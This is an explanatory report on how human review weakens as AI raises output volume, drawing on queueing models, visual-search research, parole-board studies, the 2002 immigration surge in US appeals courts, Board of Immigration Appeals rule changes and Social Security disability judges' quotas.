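# How human review weakens when AI multiplies the work to be reviewed

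## How more output leads to weaker review

Many institutions let a decision, a document or a piece of code take effect only after a person has checked it. Appeals judges read the rulings of lower courts, examiners read patent applications, and engineers read their colleagues' code. Article 14 of the EU AI Act likewise requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. These checks take hours of human attention, and AI has made the material to be checked much easier to produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting AI output, cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%.

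Upstream output is whatever people or machines produce before the check: decisions, documents, code, or actions that an AI system proposes to take. Downstream review is the checking of that output by a person with the power to correct or reject it. Review capacity is the number of reviewer hours available in a period. Naito puts the condition for full review in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in the period, L is the number of hours one item needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the review capacity. The time an item gets may differ from L. A team can always get through every item by spending less time on each, so the condition can be broken without causing a backlog.

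Once the condition fails, an institution has four options, and in practice it will probably mix them.

- It can let the queue grow. This works for a temporary surge. If work keeps arriving faster than the team can finish it, waiting times grow without limit.
- It can add reviewers, which restores the condition directly. Recruitment and training are slow, though, and Naito argues that hiring cannot keep up for long with output that compounds.
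- It can spend less time per item, where time per item is review capacity divided by the number of items reviewed. Patent examiners, for one, search less and grant more when they have fewer hours for each application.
- It can skip items, checking a sample or only those that look risky.

The last two options can lead to nominal review, in which someone records an item as reviewed although nobody examined it closely enough to change the outcome.

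### An invented example

Suppose ten reviewers have a combined 300 hours a week to check 250 items, or 72 minutes per item. One item in ten is wrong. The reviewers catch 80% of the wrong items (their detection rate) and miss 5. Then the people who produce the items start drafting with AI, and output triples to 750 items with no new reviewers. Time per item falls to 24 minutes. Assume the detection rate falls to 50%.

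| Situation | Items a week | Wrong items | Caught | Slipped through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 250 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Output triples, 24 minutes each | 750 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| The same, with half the upstream error rate | 750 | 37.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Output triples, a random third gets 72 minutes | 750 | 75 | 20 | 55 |

Output tripled, but escaped errors rose seven and a half times. The team catches almost twice as many errors as before, so by its own records it appears to be working better than ever. If the error rate before review were halved, 18.75 errors a week would still escape, nearly four times the old figure. That is 2.5% of output, slightly worse than the earlier 2%. To get back to 5 escaped errors a week, the error rate before review would have to drop from 10% to about 1.3%.

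Properly checking a third of the items and skipping the rest does even worse if reviewers choose that third at random. It beats a thin review of everything only if some warning sign helps reviewers include more than about 63% of the wrong items in that third.

This result depends on the assumption that detection falls to 50%. If detection had stayed at 80%, 15 errors would slip through, the same share of output as before. One way to check the 50% figure is to make the common assumption that each extra minute of checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in 72 minutes would then catch about 42% in 24 minutes, or somewhat more if some errors are impossible for any reviewer to catch. How quickly detection falls with less time in a real office would have to be measured.

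### Congestion

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use that curve in a model of what a sensible reviewer does when work is waiting. Tasks arrive at random at a single human team. AI writes a draft at almost no human cost, a reviewer spends r hours on it, and an error remains afterwards with probability

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the error rate with no review, p∞ is the part of that rate that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. The same team has to fix any error that review misses, which takes μ hours on average, so each draft takes an average of r + p(r)μ hours of human attention.

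The reviewer does not have to treat all drafts alike. After a glance at one (vague citations? a missing calculation?) the reviewer puts the probability of an error at π. An escaped error costs K. An hour spent on this draft also delays everything behind it in the queue, and θ is the cost of that delay. The reviewer therefore picks r to minimise the delay cost θr plus the expected loss Kπe^(−κr). The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour, so checking is worth starting only if κKπ exceeds θ. That gives a threshold,

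π* = θ / (κK)

and above it a checking time of

r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ / θ)

Drafts below the threshold θ go through unchecked. Those above it get less time as θ rises, and θ rises with the load on the team. In standard queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. That factor is 1 for a team busy half the time and 9 for a team busy 90% of the time. In one numerical illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the number of arriving drafts fixed and make risky drafts more common. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so even drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong go through unchecked. Reviewers in the model skip these checks because careful checking would delay the rest of the queue too much, not because they are lazy or biased.

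In the model, AI drafting relieves an overloaded team only when the average time to review and repair a draft, r + p(r)μ, is less than the time the task takes by hand, and enough tasks go through the AI route. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee shorter waits. In another illustration, a manual task takes one hour, while an AI draft takes half an hour to review and comes back for repair 15% of the time, for an average of 0.85 hours. Waits are still longer with AI unless the workload would keep a manual team busy more than about 76% of the time, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it.

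Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar rule for a different set-up, in which AI settles most cases and passes the doubtful ones to people. The best threshold for passing a case to a person rises as the backlog grows and falls as the AI becomes less reliable. Past a certain load, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing without limit.

Both papers present mathematical models whose parameters nobody has yet fitted to a real office. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team's time as one pool of hours and assume that longer checking does not make the errors that escape less severe. They also assume that the team that misses an error bears its consequences. If an applicant or a patient bears them instead, K is smaller for the reviewer, and the formula gives an even higher threshold.

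Reviewers may not follow such formulas closely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets up a financial brief in which checking every line takes 27 minutes and an escaped error loses 600, so a full check saves time once the error rate passes 4.5%. The reviewer in the experiment was an AI model, not a person. It checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, but not in the pattern their theory predicted.

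### Trust in the machine, and errors that are rare

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Unlike congestion, it can weaken review even when reviewers have time to spare. Naito cites research in which trust in AI was a major driver of the bias and explanations of the AI's output often failed to reduce it. Fluent output may add to the bias, since people tend to believe text that is easy to process.

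In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors, and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). That figure alone is not enough to tell whether they missed the rest because they trusted the AI, rushed, or found the errors hard to spot. These causes may also reinforce each other. Bartolucci and Vivo cite earlier work in which complacency about automation grew worse under heavier workloads.

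Good upstream output also makes review harder, because errors become rare and people are more likely to miss rare targets. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a screening game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

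If this carries over to documents and code, a more accurate AI lowers the detection rate as well as the error rate. The third row of the table would then understate how many errors get through. If detection fell from 50% to 40% because errors had become rarer, 22.5 errors would get through instead of 18.75.

It is uncertain whether this effect carries over. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 people looking for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. With targets in 2% of images, misses were 31% without the correction key and 10% with it. Many of the misses therefore came from people who had seen the target but pressed the wrong key because they answered too fast. Fleck and Mitroff also note that their participants took under three seconds per image, while radiologists spend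 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and that a 2003 radiology study found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why people miss rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They interrupted 60 searchers after a quarter of the trials to ask whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. A reviewer reading the two-hundredth clean document of the week seems at least as prone to it as someone searching for a letter T on a screen.

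Wolfe's group later tested seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback, and that this also increased false alarms.

### Fatigue and the parole judges

The best-known and most disputed evidence that long runs of decisions wear reviewers down comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). The study covered 1,112 rulings that eight judges on Israeli parole boards made over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.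 Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written refusals were about half as long. Danziger and colleagues took this as a sign that tired judges fall back on refusal. On that reading, refusal was the least-effort decision, meaning the one that takes a reviewer the least work to reach and justify.

Critics questioned the finding and offered other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) argued that prisoners with a lawyer were more likely to come up soon after a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated judges who stop for a meal when the next case looks too long for the time left. Favourable rulings take longer, so fewer of them came at the end of a session, and the simulation produced a fall of similar size without any fatigue. Lakens, in *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus), dismissed the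 finding, arguing that no psychological mechanism could plausibly have so large an effect. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objected that the study was often used to argue for AI in courts even though its validity is doubtful.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original authors, analysed new data from the same boards in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Across 804 rulings, they found that the success rate fell from about 60% to about 30%. The drop persisted when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer and when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Their tests gave little support to Glöckner's account. They also acknowledge a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, in which earlier applicants were less likely to succeed.

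Case order now seems likely to affect these parole boards' rulings, perhaps by half as much as the famous estimate, but the cause is unsettled. This is weak evidence either way about how volume affects review, because the studies compare early and late cases within a session, not light and heavy caseloads, and provide no way to tell which rulings were correct.

### Measuring the quality of review

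An institution cannot tell from its own records how many errors got through review, though that number matters most. In Naito's notation, if there are V items, each with error probability p, and reviewers detect errors at rate d, the institution sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Three measures are meant to estimate the missed errors.

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that a higher body overturns. It is easy to obtain because courts and agencies already record it, but it depends on both the quality of the decisions and how carefully the higher body reviews them. In the invented example, the reviewers reject 8% of items before the surge (20 of 250) and 5% afterwards (37.5 of 750). Someone watching that rate would conclude that the items had improved, although one in ten is still wrong. Appeals also distort the rate, because the higher body sees only the cases that somebody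 had the money and persistence to bring.

In blind re-review, a second reviewer checks a sample of finished items without knowing the first result. This can catch errors that nobody appealed, but reviewing 50 items at 72 minutes each takes 60 hours, a fifth of the example team's week. A sample of 50 is also too small to show reliably that errors have increased. Even a perfect second reviewer would find, on average, about one error in 50 accepted items before the surge and between two and three after it, and about a quarter of the later samples would contain one error or none.

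Real second reviewers also share the first one's weaknesses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Two reviewers can agree because both overlooked the same thing, and in fields such as asylum or parole they can disagree only because the question was close.

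A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. Of the measures, only seeding errors gives a detection rate directly, as in the study of physicians and patient messages. The rate is more reliable the more closely the planted mistakes resemble real ones. The types of mistakes planted also matter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI checkers are particularly bad at noticing omissions, while the physicians missed omissions and factual errors about equally. A test that planted only false statements would therefore overstate how well AI checkers catch mistakes.

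Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers among the real ones and told participants how they had done on the known ones. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real images throughout. Raising their share among the known images from 20% to 50% made participants miss fewer cancerous cells in the real images but raise more false alarms. An office that plants many errors and gives reviewers feedback on them may therefore measure a higher detection rate than its reviewers would sustain once the planting stopped.

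## US appeals courts after a surge of immigration cases

In 2002 the US Justice Department sped up its internal review of deportation cases, and much of the resulting work went to two federal appeals courts that had no say in the change. This was a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for some offices and not others, so that researchers can estimate its effect without a planned trial.

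In an ordinary civil case, a federal district court rules first, and the losing side can appeal to a regional appeals court, called a circuit court. In a deportation case, an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, rules first. The losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the department, and then directly to a circuit court. The Supreme Court hears only about eighty cases a year, so the circuit court's ruling is almost always final.

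### How the surge began

The Board of Immigration Appeals received fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998, according to the preamble to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's rule *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). In 1999 the Justice Department began to let a single Board member, instead of a panel of three, uphold some decisions without writing an opinion. In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases, and a month later the Board extended this "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. A further rule that August required the Board to affirm without an opinion in every case that met the criteria. The department also cut the Board from 23 authorised members to 11.

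Affirming now took the Board the least effort, because a member who agreed with the immigration judge did not have to explain why. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) recounts that the Board's output doubled almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, over half of them were summary orders with no explanation, and a larger share of the people who lost took their cases to federal court.

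About three quarters of those people had first gone before an immigration judge in the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) or the Ninth (California and much of the West), so their appeals had to go to those circuits' courts. Caseloads in both circuits rose by more than 40%. The Second Circuit received about 2,400 more agency appeals in 2005 than in 2001. The other circuits were much less affected. The courts' capacity to review cases hardly grew, because Congress had created no new appellate judgeships since 1990 and the courts' staffing budget did not grow much.

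### Reversals in unrelated civil cases

Some judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads made appeals courts more deferential to lower courts. Judge Ruggero Aldisert's explanation was that a reversal requires a researched opinion and an affirmance often does not. Reversal rates had fallen as caseloads grew, but long-run statistics could not show whether deference was the cause, because the rates would also fall if people were bringing more weak appeals.

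To isolate the effect of workload, Bert Huang, a law professor at Columbia, studied civil appeals from the district courts, such as disputes over contracts, injuries, employment and copyright. The same appeals judges and staff handled these and the immigration cases. He excluded the immigration cases because their quality had changed along with their number, and either change could have affected their outcomes. The surge had bypassed the district courts, so it could not have changed how carefully district judges handled the civil cases. Huang also left out criminal appeals and prisoners' lawsuits because new statutes and Supreme Court rulings on sentencing could have shifted their outcomes.

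He then compared the two flooded circuits with the nine other numbered circuits from late 1997 to late 2005, using a method known as difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the other circuits from the change in the flooded ones, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the circuits equally.

Huang counted a case as reversed if the appeals court undid any part of the ruling below or sent the case back. Between 1999 and 2001, the reversal rate averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, it was about four percentage points lower in each, while rates in the comparison circuits stayed fairly flat. Relative to the earlier averages, the rate fell by roughly 40% in the Second Circuit and 30% in the Ninth.

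| Civil appeals included | Fall in reversal rate, Second Circuit | Fall in reversal rate, Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 points | 3.9 to 4.2 points |
| Only cases where every party had a lawyer | 4.8 to 5.1 points | 4.5 to 4.7 points |
| Same, and the federal government was not a party | 6.0 to 6.7 points | 3.6 to 4.0 points |

The ranges come from two assumptions about how long the surge took to affect the courts' work. Reversal rates had been rising before 2002. If they would have kept rising without the surge, the surge lowered them by a little over five points. Huang preferred the smaller estimate because the rise probably reflected the Second Circuit's recovery from an earlier crisis.

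An earlier vacancy crisis in the Second Circuit provides another test of how workload affects review, because the number of judges changed instead of the number of cases. Vacancies grew from 1996 until five of the court's thirteen seats were empty in the spring of 1998, and the chief judge declared a judicial emergency. The Senate, which had been blocking nominees, confirmed four in the second half of that year. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and rebounded sharply once new judges arrived. In the neighbouring Third Circuit, which has fourteen judges and covers a similar territory, reversals stayed roughly level through both the vacancy crisis and the later surge in immigration cases.

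### Other explanations

Changes in the judges' politics do not easily explain this pattern. Four of the five judges who left during the vacancy crisis were Republican appointees, and President Clinton chose their replacements, so the court's share of Democratic appointees rose both when reversals fell and when they recovered. During the surge, the Second and Third Circuits gained judges appointed by President Bush at about the same rate, yet only the Second reversed less often.

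Weaker civil appeals could also have lowered the rate, but the number of civil appeals declined gradually in the flooded circuits, as it did elsewhere, with no abrupt shift in 2002. The rate also falls when cases without lawyers are left out. The immigration cases may also have overstretched the government's lawyers and changed how well they did in their other work, but the rate still falls in the last row of the table, which excludes the cases in which they appeared.

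Huang also considered whether direct disruption from the September 11, 2001 attacks could explain the drop in reversals. Such disruption should have produced a sudden change followed by a recovery, but the drop grew over several years. It also appeared in the Ninth Circuit, far from the attacks, but not in the circuits covering New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia.

Huang did not fully rule out timing as an explanation for the lower reversal rate. A busy court might decide easy cases first and put off the hard ones, which would lower the rate for a while without any change in how it judged them. Huang grouped the appeals by filing date as well as end date, and those filed during the surge still led to fewer reversals. This weakens the timing explanation, though the slowest of the later appeals may not have finished by the end of the study.

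His data did not identify individual judges, so he could not tell whether they read less, relied more on staff lawyers or became quicker to rule that an appellant had raised an argument too late. The estimates may also be less precise than the table suggests, because only two of the eleven circuits had the surge. But the vacancy crisis produced the same result from a different cause, which makes the finding more credible.

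### Attempts to repeat the finding

Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, used the same court administration data as Huang and found the same falls and recovery in the Second Circuit. This confirms that Huang read the records correctly, but it is not independent evidence. In CourtListener, a public database of court opinions, Howell found that the number of reversals stayed flat throughout.

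Howell plausibly blames the database, which has nearly all the opinions that set precedent but far fewer of the others. If reversals that set precedent held steady while total reversals fell, the surge may have mainly reduced reversals in routine cases that ended in short, unpublished orders.

Howell's main study instead tested whether courts reverse more often when they gain judges, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31. (The paper's results table gives the rise as 0.3 points, not 0.5.) For a court that gained six judges, the interval would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as Huang's.

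Howell's null result is weak evidence against Huang. Only four courts gained four or more judges at once, and the estimated effect changed sign under other definitions of a large expansion. The software that classified opinions as reversals or affirmances gave a different answer from a human reader about 14% of the time. Howell also could not separate the effect of lighter caseloads from that of the new judges' views, or observe how many cases each judge handled.

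The federal results are mixed too. Adding judges to the circuits had no significant effect, though most of the additions came in 1978, when nearly every circuit grew at once and few were left for comparison. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit set up a separate panel for bankruptcy appeals, which reduced its ordinary judges' workload. In Howell's analysis of individual opinions, reversals in the circuit's other cases then rose 1.5 points relative to other circuits, but the increase was not statistically significant in the analysis of yearly averages.

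Huang's study remains the strongest causal evidence here, but it covers only two courts. It seems safe to conclude that overload reduced reversals in those courts at that time. The size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere, as Huang warned, because courts differ in their mix of cases and in how they absorb extra work.

### More deference or more error?

Better rulings by the district courts are an unlikely explanation for the lower reversal rate, because Huang's study uses a surge that did not reach those courts. The circuits that received the surge almost certainly became more deferential. It is harder to establish whether they also made more mistakes, since appeals courts sometimes overturn correct rulings.

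Suppose that the rulings under appeal were as good as before. The four-point fall then consists of two parts. Let a be the share of appeals in which the court used to correct a wrong ruling and now leaves it standing. Let b be the share in which it used to overturn a right ruling and now does not. Then

a + b = 4 percentage points

change in wrong outcomes = a − b

The share of appeals decided wrongly rose only if more than half of the lost reversals had been deserved. If deserved reversals made up three of the four percentage points lost, that share rose by two points. If they made up only one, it fell by two.

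Huang suggested that the extra deference might have been sensible. An appeals judge's main advantage over a trial judge is time to study the question. A judge who loses that time has less reason to think the trial judge was wrong. Forcing a rushed court to reverse as often as before might introduce errors instead of correcting them. He called this adaptive deference.

This is a good argument against setting a reversal target for overloaded courts, but a weaker one for concluding that the surge did no harm. The two circuits could have deferred more before 2002 if they had thought it would make their decisions more accurate, and they had more time then to judge whether it would. Deferring more when time is short probably limits the damage from lost time but doesn't undo it. If Aldisert was right that judges sometimes affirm because it is quicker, the damage is worse, because many of the lost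 reversals would have been deserved. Blind re-review of civil appeals from before and during the surge could help distinguish between these accounts.

A court can apply a legal standard less strictly while still citing the same standard in its written opinions. Huang called the result a "silent split" when it leaves some circuits more lenient than others. The Supreme Court would be unlikely to notice, because it looks mainly for conflicts in what circuits say the law is. Litigants do not seem to have noticed either, as they kept filing civil appeals at much the same rate.

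The surge also harmed people whose cases had nothing to do with immigration. Checking quality only in the immigration cases would have missed this harm. Many AI-drafted filings in one area of law could weaken review in another in the same way.

### The immigration judges' quota and the Board's backlog

Pressure for speed later reached the immigration judges. In March 2018 the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the part of the Justice Department that contains both the immigration courts and the Board, told them to complete 700 cases a year, or nearly three every working day, starting that October. Social Security's disability judges already had an annual target. The immigration judges also had to keep their remand rate, which measures how often higher bodies sent their cases back, below 15%. This second target could protect quality only if those bodies were catching mistakes, and it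 would be easy to meet if the Board affirmed almost everything. The agency suspended the quota in October 2021.

The Board's backlog grew more than fivefold, from 37,285 pending appeals in fiscal year 2015 to 202,946 at the end of fiscal year 2025. The department expanded the Board to 28 members by 2024, then reduced it to 15 authorised positions in 2025 because, it said, a larger Board had not reliably decided more cases. The Executive Office for Immigration Review points out that 28 members completed 8,405 cases in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025, while 10 to 13 permanent members and six temporary ones completed 11,473 in the last quarter.

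Those figures come to about 300 cases per member in the first quarter and between 600 and 720 in the last. Unless members worked much longer hours or staff took over more of the work, the time members spent on each case fell by at least half. Completions alone cannot show whether the Board had become more efficient or less careful. Even at the faster pace, clearing the backlog would take more than four years with no new appeals.

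The agency's statistics had misled it before. In 2012 the department's inspector general found that the agency was reporting an average of 54 days for appeals decided by one member, but it started counting late, and the whole process took 372 days.

### The 2026 rule

On February 6, 2026, the agency issued an interim rule that would have made full review by the Board discretionary. The Board would dismiss nearly every new appeal unless a majority of its permanent members voted within 10 days of filing to hear it. Dismissal was already the easiest decision to reach, and under the rule it would happen by default. The rule also cut the time to appeal from 30 days to 10 in most cases, with an exception for many asylum claims, and treated any argument missing from the initial notice of appeal as abandoned.

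The government argued that the Board could not clear its backlog while reviewing every new case, and that full review was rarely useful. Between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, the Board had upheld 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about 0.2%. The Executive Office for Immigration Review said quick dismissals would let people go to federal court sooner and let the Board concentrate on new or difficult legal questions. It also argued that delay benefits people who have no valid claim but want to stay in the country.

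The 0.2% figure leaves out cases that the Board sent back to an immigration judge, which can also change the result. More importantly, the government treated the figure as evidence that review was unnecessary, when it could equally be a sign that review had become nominal.

Five legal and social service organisations sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the required public consultation, undermined the right to a lawyer and to meaningful review, and acted arbitrarily. *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reports that only 33% of people in removal proceedings had a lawyer in 2024. Finding one within 10 days would have been hard, especially from detention. One of the plaintiffs also objected, in the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights' *Order Halts Implementation of Dangerous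 Steps that Would Have Dismantled Safeguards* (2026), that the Board could have dismissed appeals before a transcript of the hearing existed. The agency had said the Board would consider the entire record before it, but without a transcript that record could lack the disputed testimony.

The rule could also have sent another wave of cases to the federal courts. The agency expected no significant increase because it reasoned that the same people would petition a court after losing at the Board, though it conceded that faster decisions might mean more petitions each year. Experience from 2002 suggests a larger effect, because the proportion of people who went to court rose along with the number of decisions. Under the new rule, the Board might also dismiss appeals it would previously have granted, which would give those immigrants a strong reason to go to court. The agency reasoned that these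 appeals could not add to the courts' work because no court reviews a case that the immigrant has won, but this assumes that the Board would still grant them.

On March 8, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss struck down its central parts, including automatic dismissal, the 10-day deadline and the provision on abandoned arguments. He ruled that the agency should have consulted the public before making such large changes. He did not decide whether the agency could adopt the same changes after a proper consultation. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* lists a March 13 memo in which the agency's director confirmed that the deadline was still 30 days.

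The judge declined to suspend the other provisions, mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown that these would cause irreparable harm. *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) explains that both sides must now file their briefs at the same time, within 20 days, and can reply to each other only if the Board allows it. Immigration judges no longer check the transcripts of their oral decisions. The Board must decide a case within 90 days of completing the record, or 180 days if a panel of three hears it. Similar time limits existed before, but the rule removed the Board head's power to extend them or to hold cases until a relevant court ruling arrived.

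In June 2026 the lawsuit was on hold while the government consulted the public and prepared a final rule. Until the government issues that rule, the Board must still consider appeals on their merits unless one of the older, narrow grounds for dismissal applies.

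## Social Security disability judges and their annual quota

Before immigration judges had a quota, the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays benefits to people whose disabilities keep them from working, set one for its disability judges. In 2007 it told each judge to finish 500 to 700 cases a year. These judges review claims that someone else has already refused, and granting a claim often takes less work than refusing it again. Pressure for speed might therefore make them overturn too many refusals, whereas the overloaded appeals courts overturned fewer decisions.

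A claim starts at a state office, where staff decide it from the medical and work records. A claimant who loses can usually ask another examiner to look again, and can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge reads the file, questions the claimant and sometimes medical or job experts, and decides. A staff writer usually drafts the decision, which the judge edits and signs. Claimants who lose again can go to SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. By law, SSA cannot give its judges performance appraisals or tell them how to decide a case, and it must show good cause to an independent board before removing one.

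### How the agency chose the number

The target was one of 38 measures to reduce a backlog of hearing requests. It counts dispositions, which include decisions and dismissals, such as when a claimant fails to turn up. The chief judge at the time wrote that the number was reasonable given historical data and the experience of some judges.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later looked for that data and reported in *Social Security Disability* (2021) that SSA had not documented what it used. Officials said that most judges were already finishing at least 500 cases a year, but GAO found that only 34% to 43% had done so in each of the three fiscal years up to 2007. That count includes judges who worked only part of the year. SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, counted fully available judges separately. In fiscal year 2006, these 895 judges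 processed 434,498 cases, or about 485 each. The bottom of the range was therefore close to what an average full-time judge already did, and the top was far above it.

GAO also surveyed all 58 judges in six hearing offices, received 54 replies, and held 13 discussion groups with 42 judges. Forty-seven of the 54 respondents (87%) said the target was too high, and the same number said SSA put too much emphasis on productivity. GAO chose the offices for their variety, so the results do not represent all of the roughly 1,350 judges. Judges also have an obvious interest in a lower target, but they did not criticize everything, and 34 of the 54 said the agency's emphasis on quality was about right.

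The share of full-time judges who met the target fell from 81% in 2019 to 18% in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017), which also counts new and part-time judges, found that the share fell from 59% in 2010 to 26% in 2016. The target stayed the same, so other factors must explain the swings. SSA credited much of the recovery by 2019 to the nearly 700 decision writers it hired in 2018 and 2019, and some of it to closer oversight of judges.

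SSA calls the number an "expectation". Davidson (2021), in *Social Security judges must resolve 500 to 700 disputes per year*, reports that judges prefer "quota" because the agency disciplines those who fall short. From 2008 to 2020, it reprimanded 48 judges over productivity or performance and removed two of them. Most judges worried more about losing permission to work from home. To keep it, they had to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month and move cases along on time.

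### Hours per case

If a judge works 1,800 hours a year, roughly a 40-hour week less holidays and leave, finishing 500 cases allows 3.6 hours for each, and finishing 700 allows about 2.6. In that time the judge has to read the file, hold the hearing, reach a decision, write instructions for the drafter and correct the draft.

Dismissals take less time than decisions. An earlier audit, GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), found that dismissals made up 13% to 18% of dispositions. If they took no time, a judge who finished 500 cases would have about 4.2 hours for each decision. Unpaid work adds a little time. In the 2021 audit, 38 of the 54 judges said they had worked without pay or given up leave in the previous year, although SSA recorded less than four days of forfeited hours per judge in 2019.

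The average case file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020. A 2015 rule required claimants to submit all the evidence they knew of, and one office's chief judge told GAO that files were probably growing because lawyers could now send records electronically. A judge who only read for 3.6 hours would have had 78 seconds per page in 2008 and 14 seconds in 2020. Many pages are duplicates, and SSA says judges have found acceptable ways to get through large files faster. But judges told GAO that a few sentences among hundreds of pages of medical notes can decide a case.

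Even without a surge in cases, judges can be overloaded if each case takes longer to review. In the condition V × L ≤ C, SSA kept its target for V fixed while L, the time a proper review needs, kept rising. Of the 54 judges, 44 said that file size greatly affected their ability to meet the target. SSA did not reassess the target.

### Why haste may favour granting

For a disability judge in a hurry, granting a claim is often the easiest decision. Claimants can appeal a refusal, so the judge must address all the evidence in writing. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Factors Related to Decreased Administrative Law Judge Productivity* (2017) confirms that refusals typically take longer. Successful claimants rarely appeal, and no government lawyer argues against the claim at the hearing. A judge can also grant a claim from the file without a hearing. Until about 2010, SSA generally reviewed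 only decisions that claimants had appealed, so almost nobody checked the grants. One judge told GAO that under a constant push for numbers "more decisions will be favorable because they are quicker."

The judges' union took this argument to court in April 2013, claiming that the quota interfered with judges' independence by pressing them to grant claims they might otherwise refuse. A federal district court dismissed the case, and the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in 2015. The appeals court treated the case as a dispute over working conditions, which federal employees have to pursue through the civil service system. As a result, no court examined whether the quota had changed any decisions.

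In December 2014, staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded that the pressure had led some judges to make improper decisions. The committee urged SSA to suspend its targets until an independent study measured how long the work takes. The agency declined to suspend the targets or have the study done.

A scandal at the hearing office in Huntington, West Virginia, drew the most attention to careless grants. Judge David Daugherty assigned himself cases brought by Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer who was paying him, although SSA's rules required the office to rotate cases among its judges. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2011 that Daugherty had decided 1,284 cases in fiscal year 2010 and granted benefits in all but four. Both men pleaded guilty in 2017, and a court sentenced Daugherty to four years in prison for his part in what the Justice Department called a $550 million fraud.

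Daugherty granted claims because he was bribed, so his case is poor evidence that quotas make honest judges more generous. It does illustrate the danger of checking only refusals, because a judge who grants nearly every claim prompts few appeals and scores very well on output.

### Do faster judges grant more often?

*Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014), by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, identified 44 judges who, in at least two years between 2007 and 2013, had finished 700 or more cases and granted at least 85% of those they decided. The auditors randomly sampled 275 of these judges' roughly 180,000 grants and sent 216 doubtful ones to SSA's quality staff. The staff would have let 88 stand, reversed 5 and returned 108 to the judge for a new decision.

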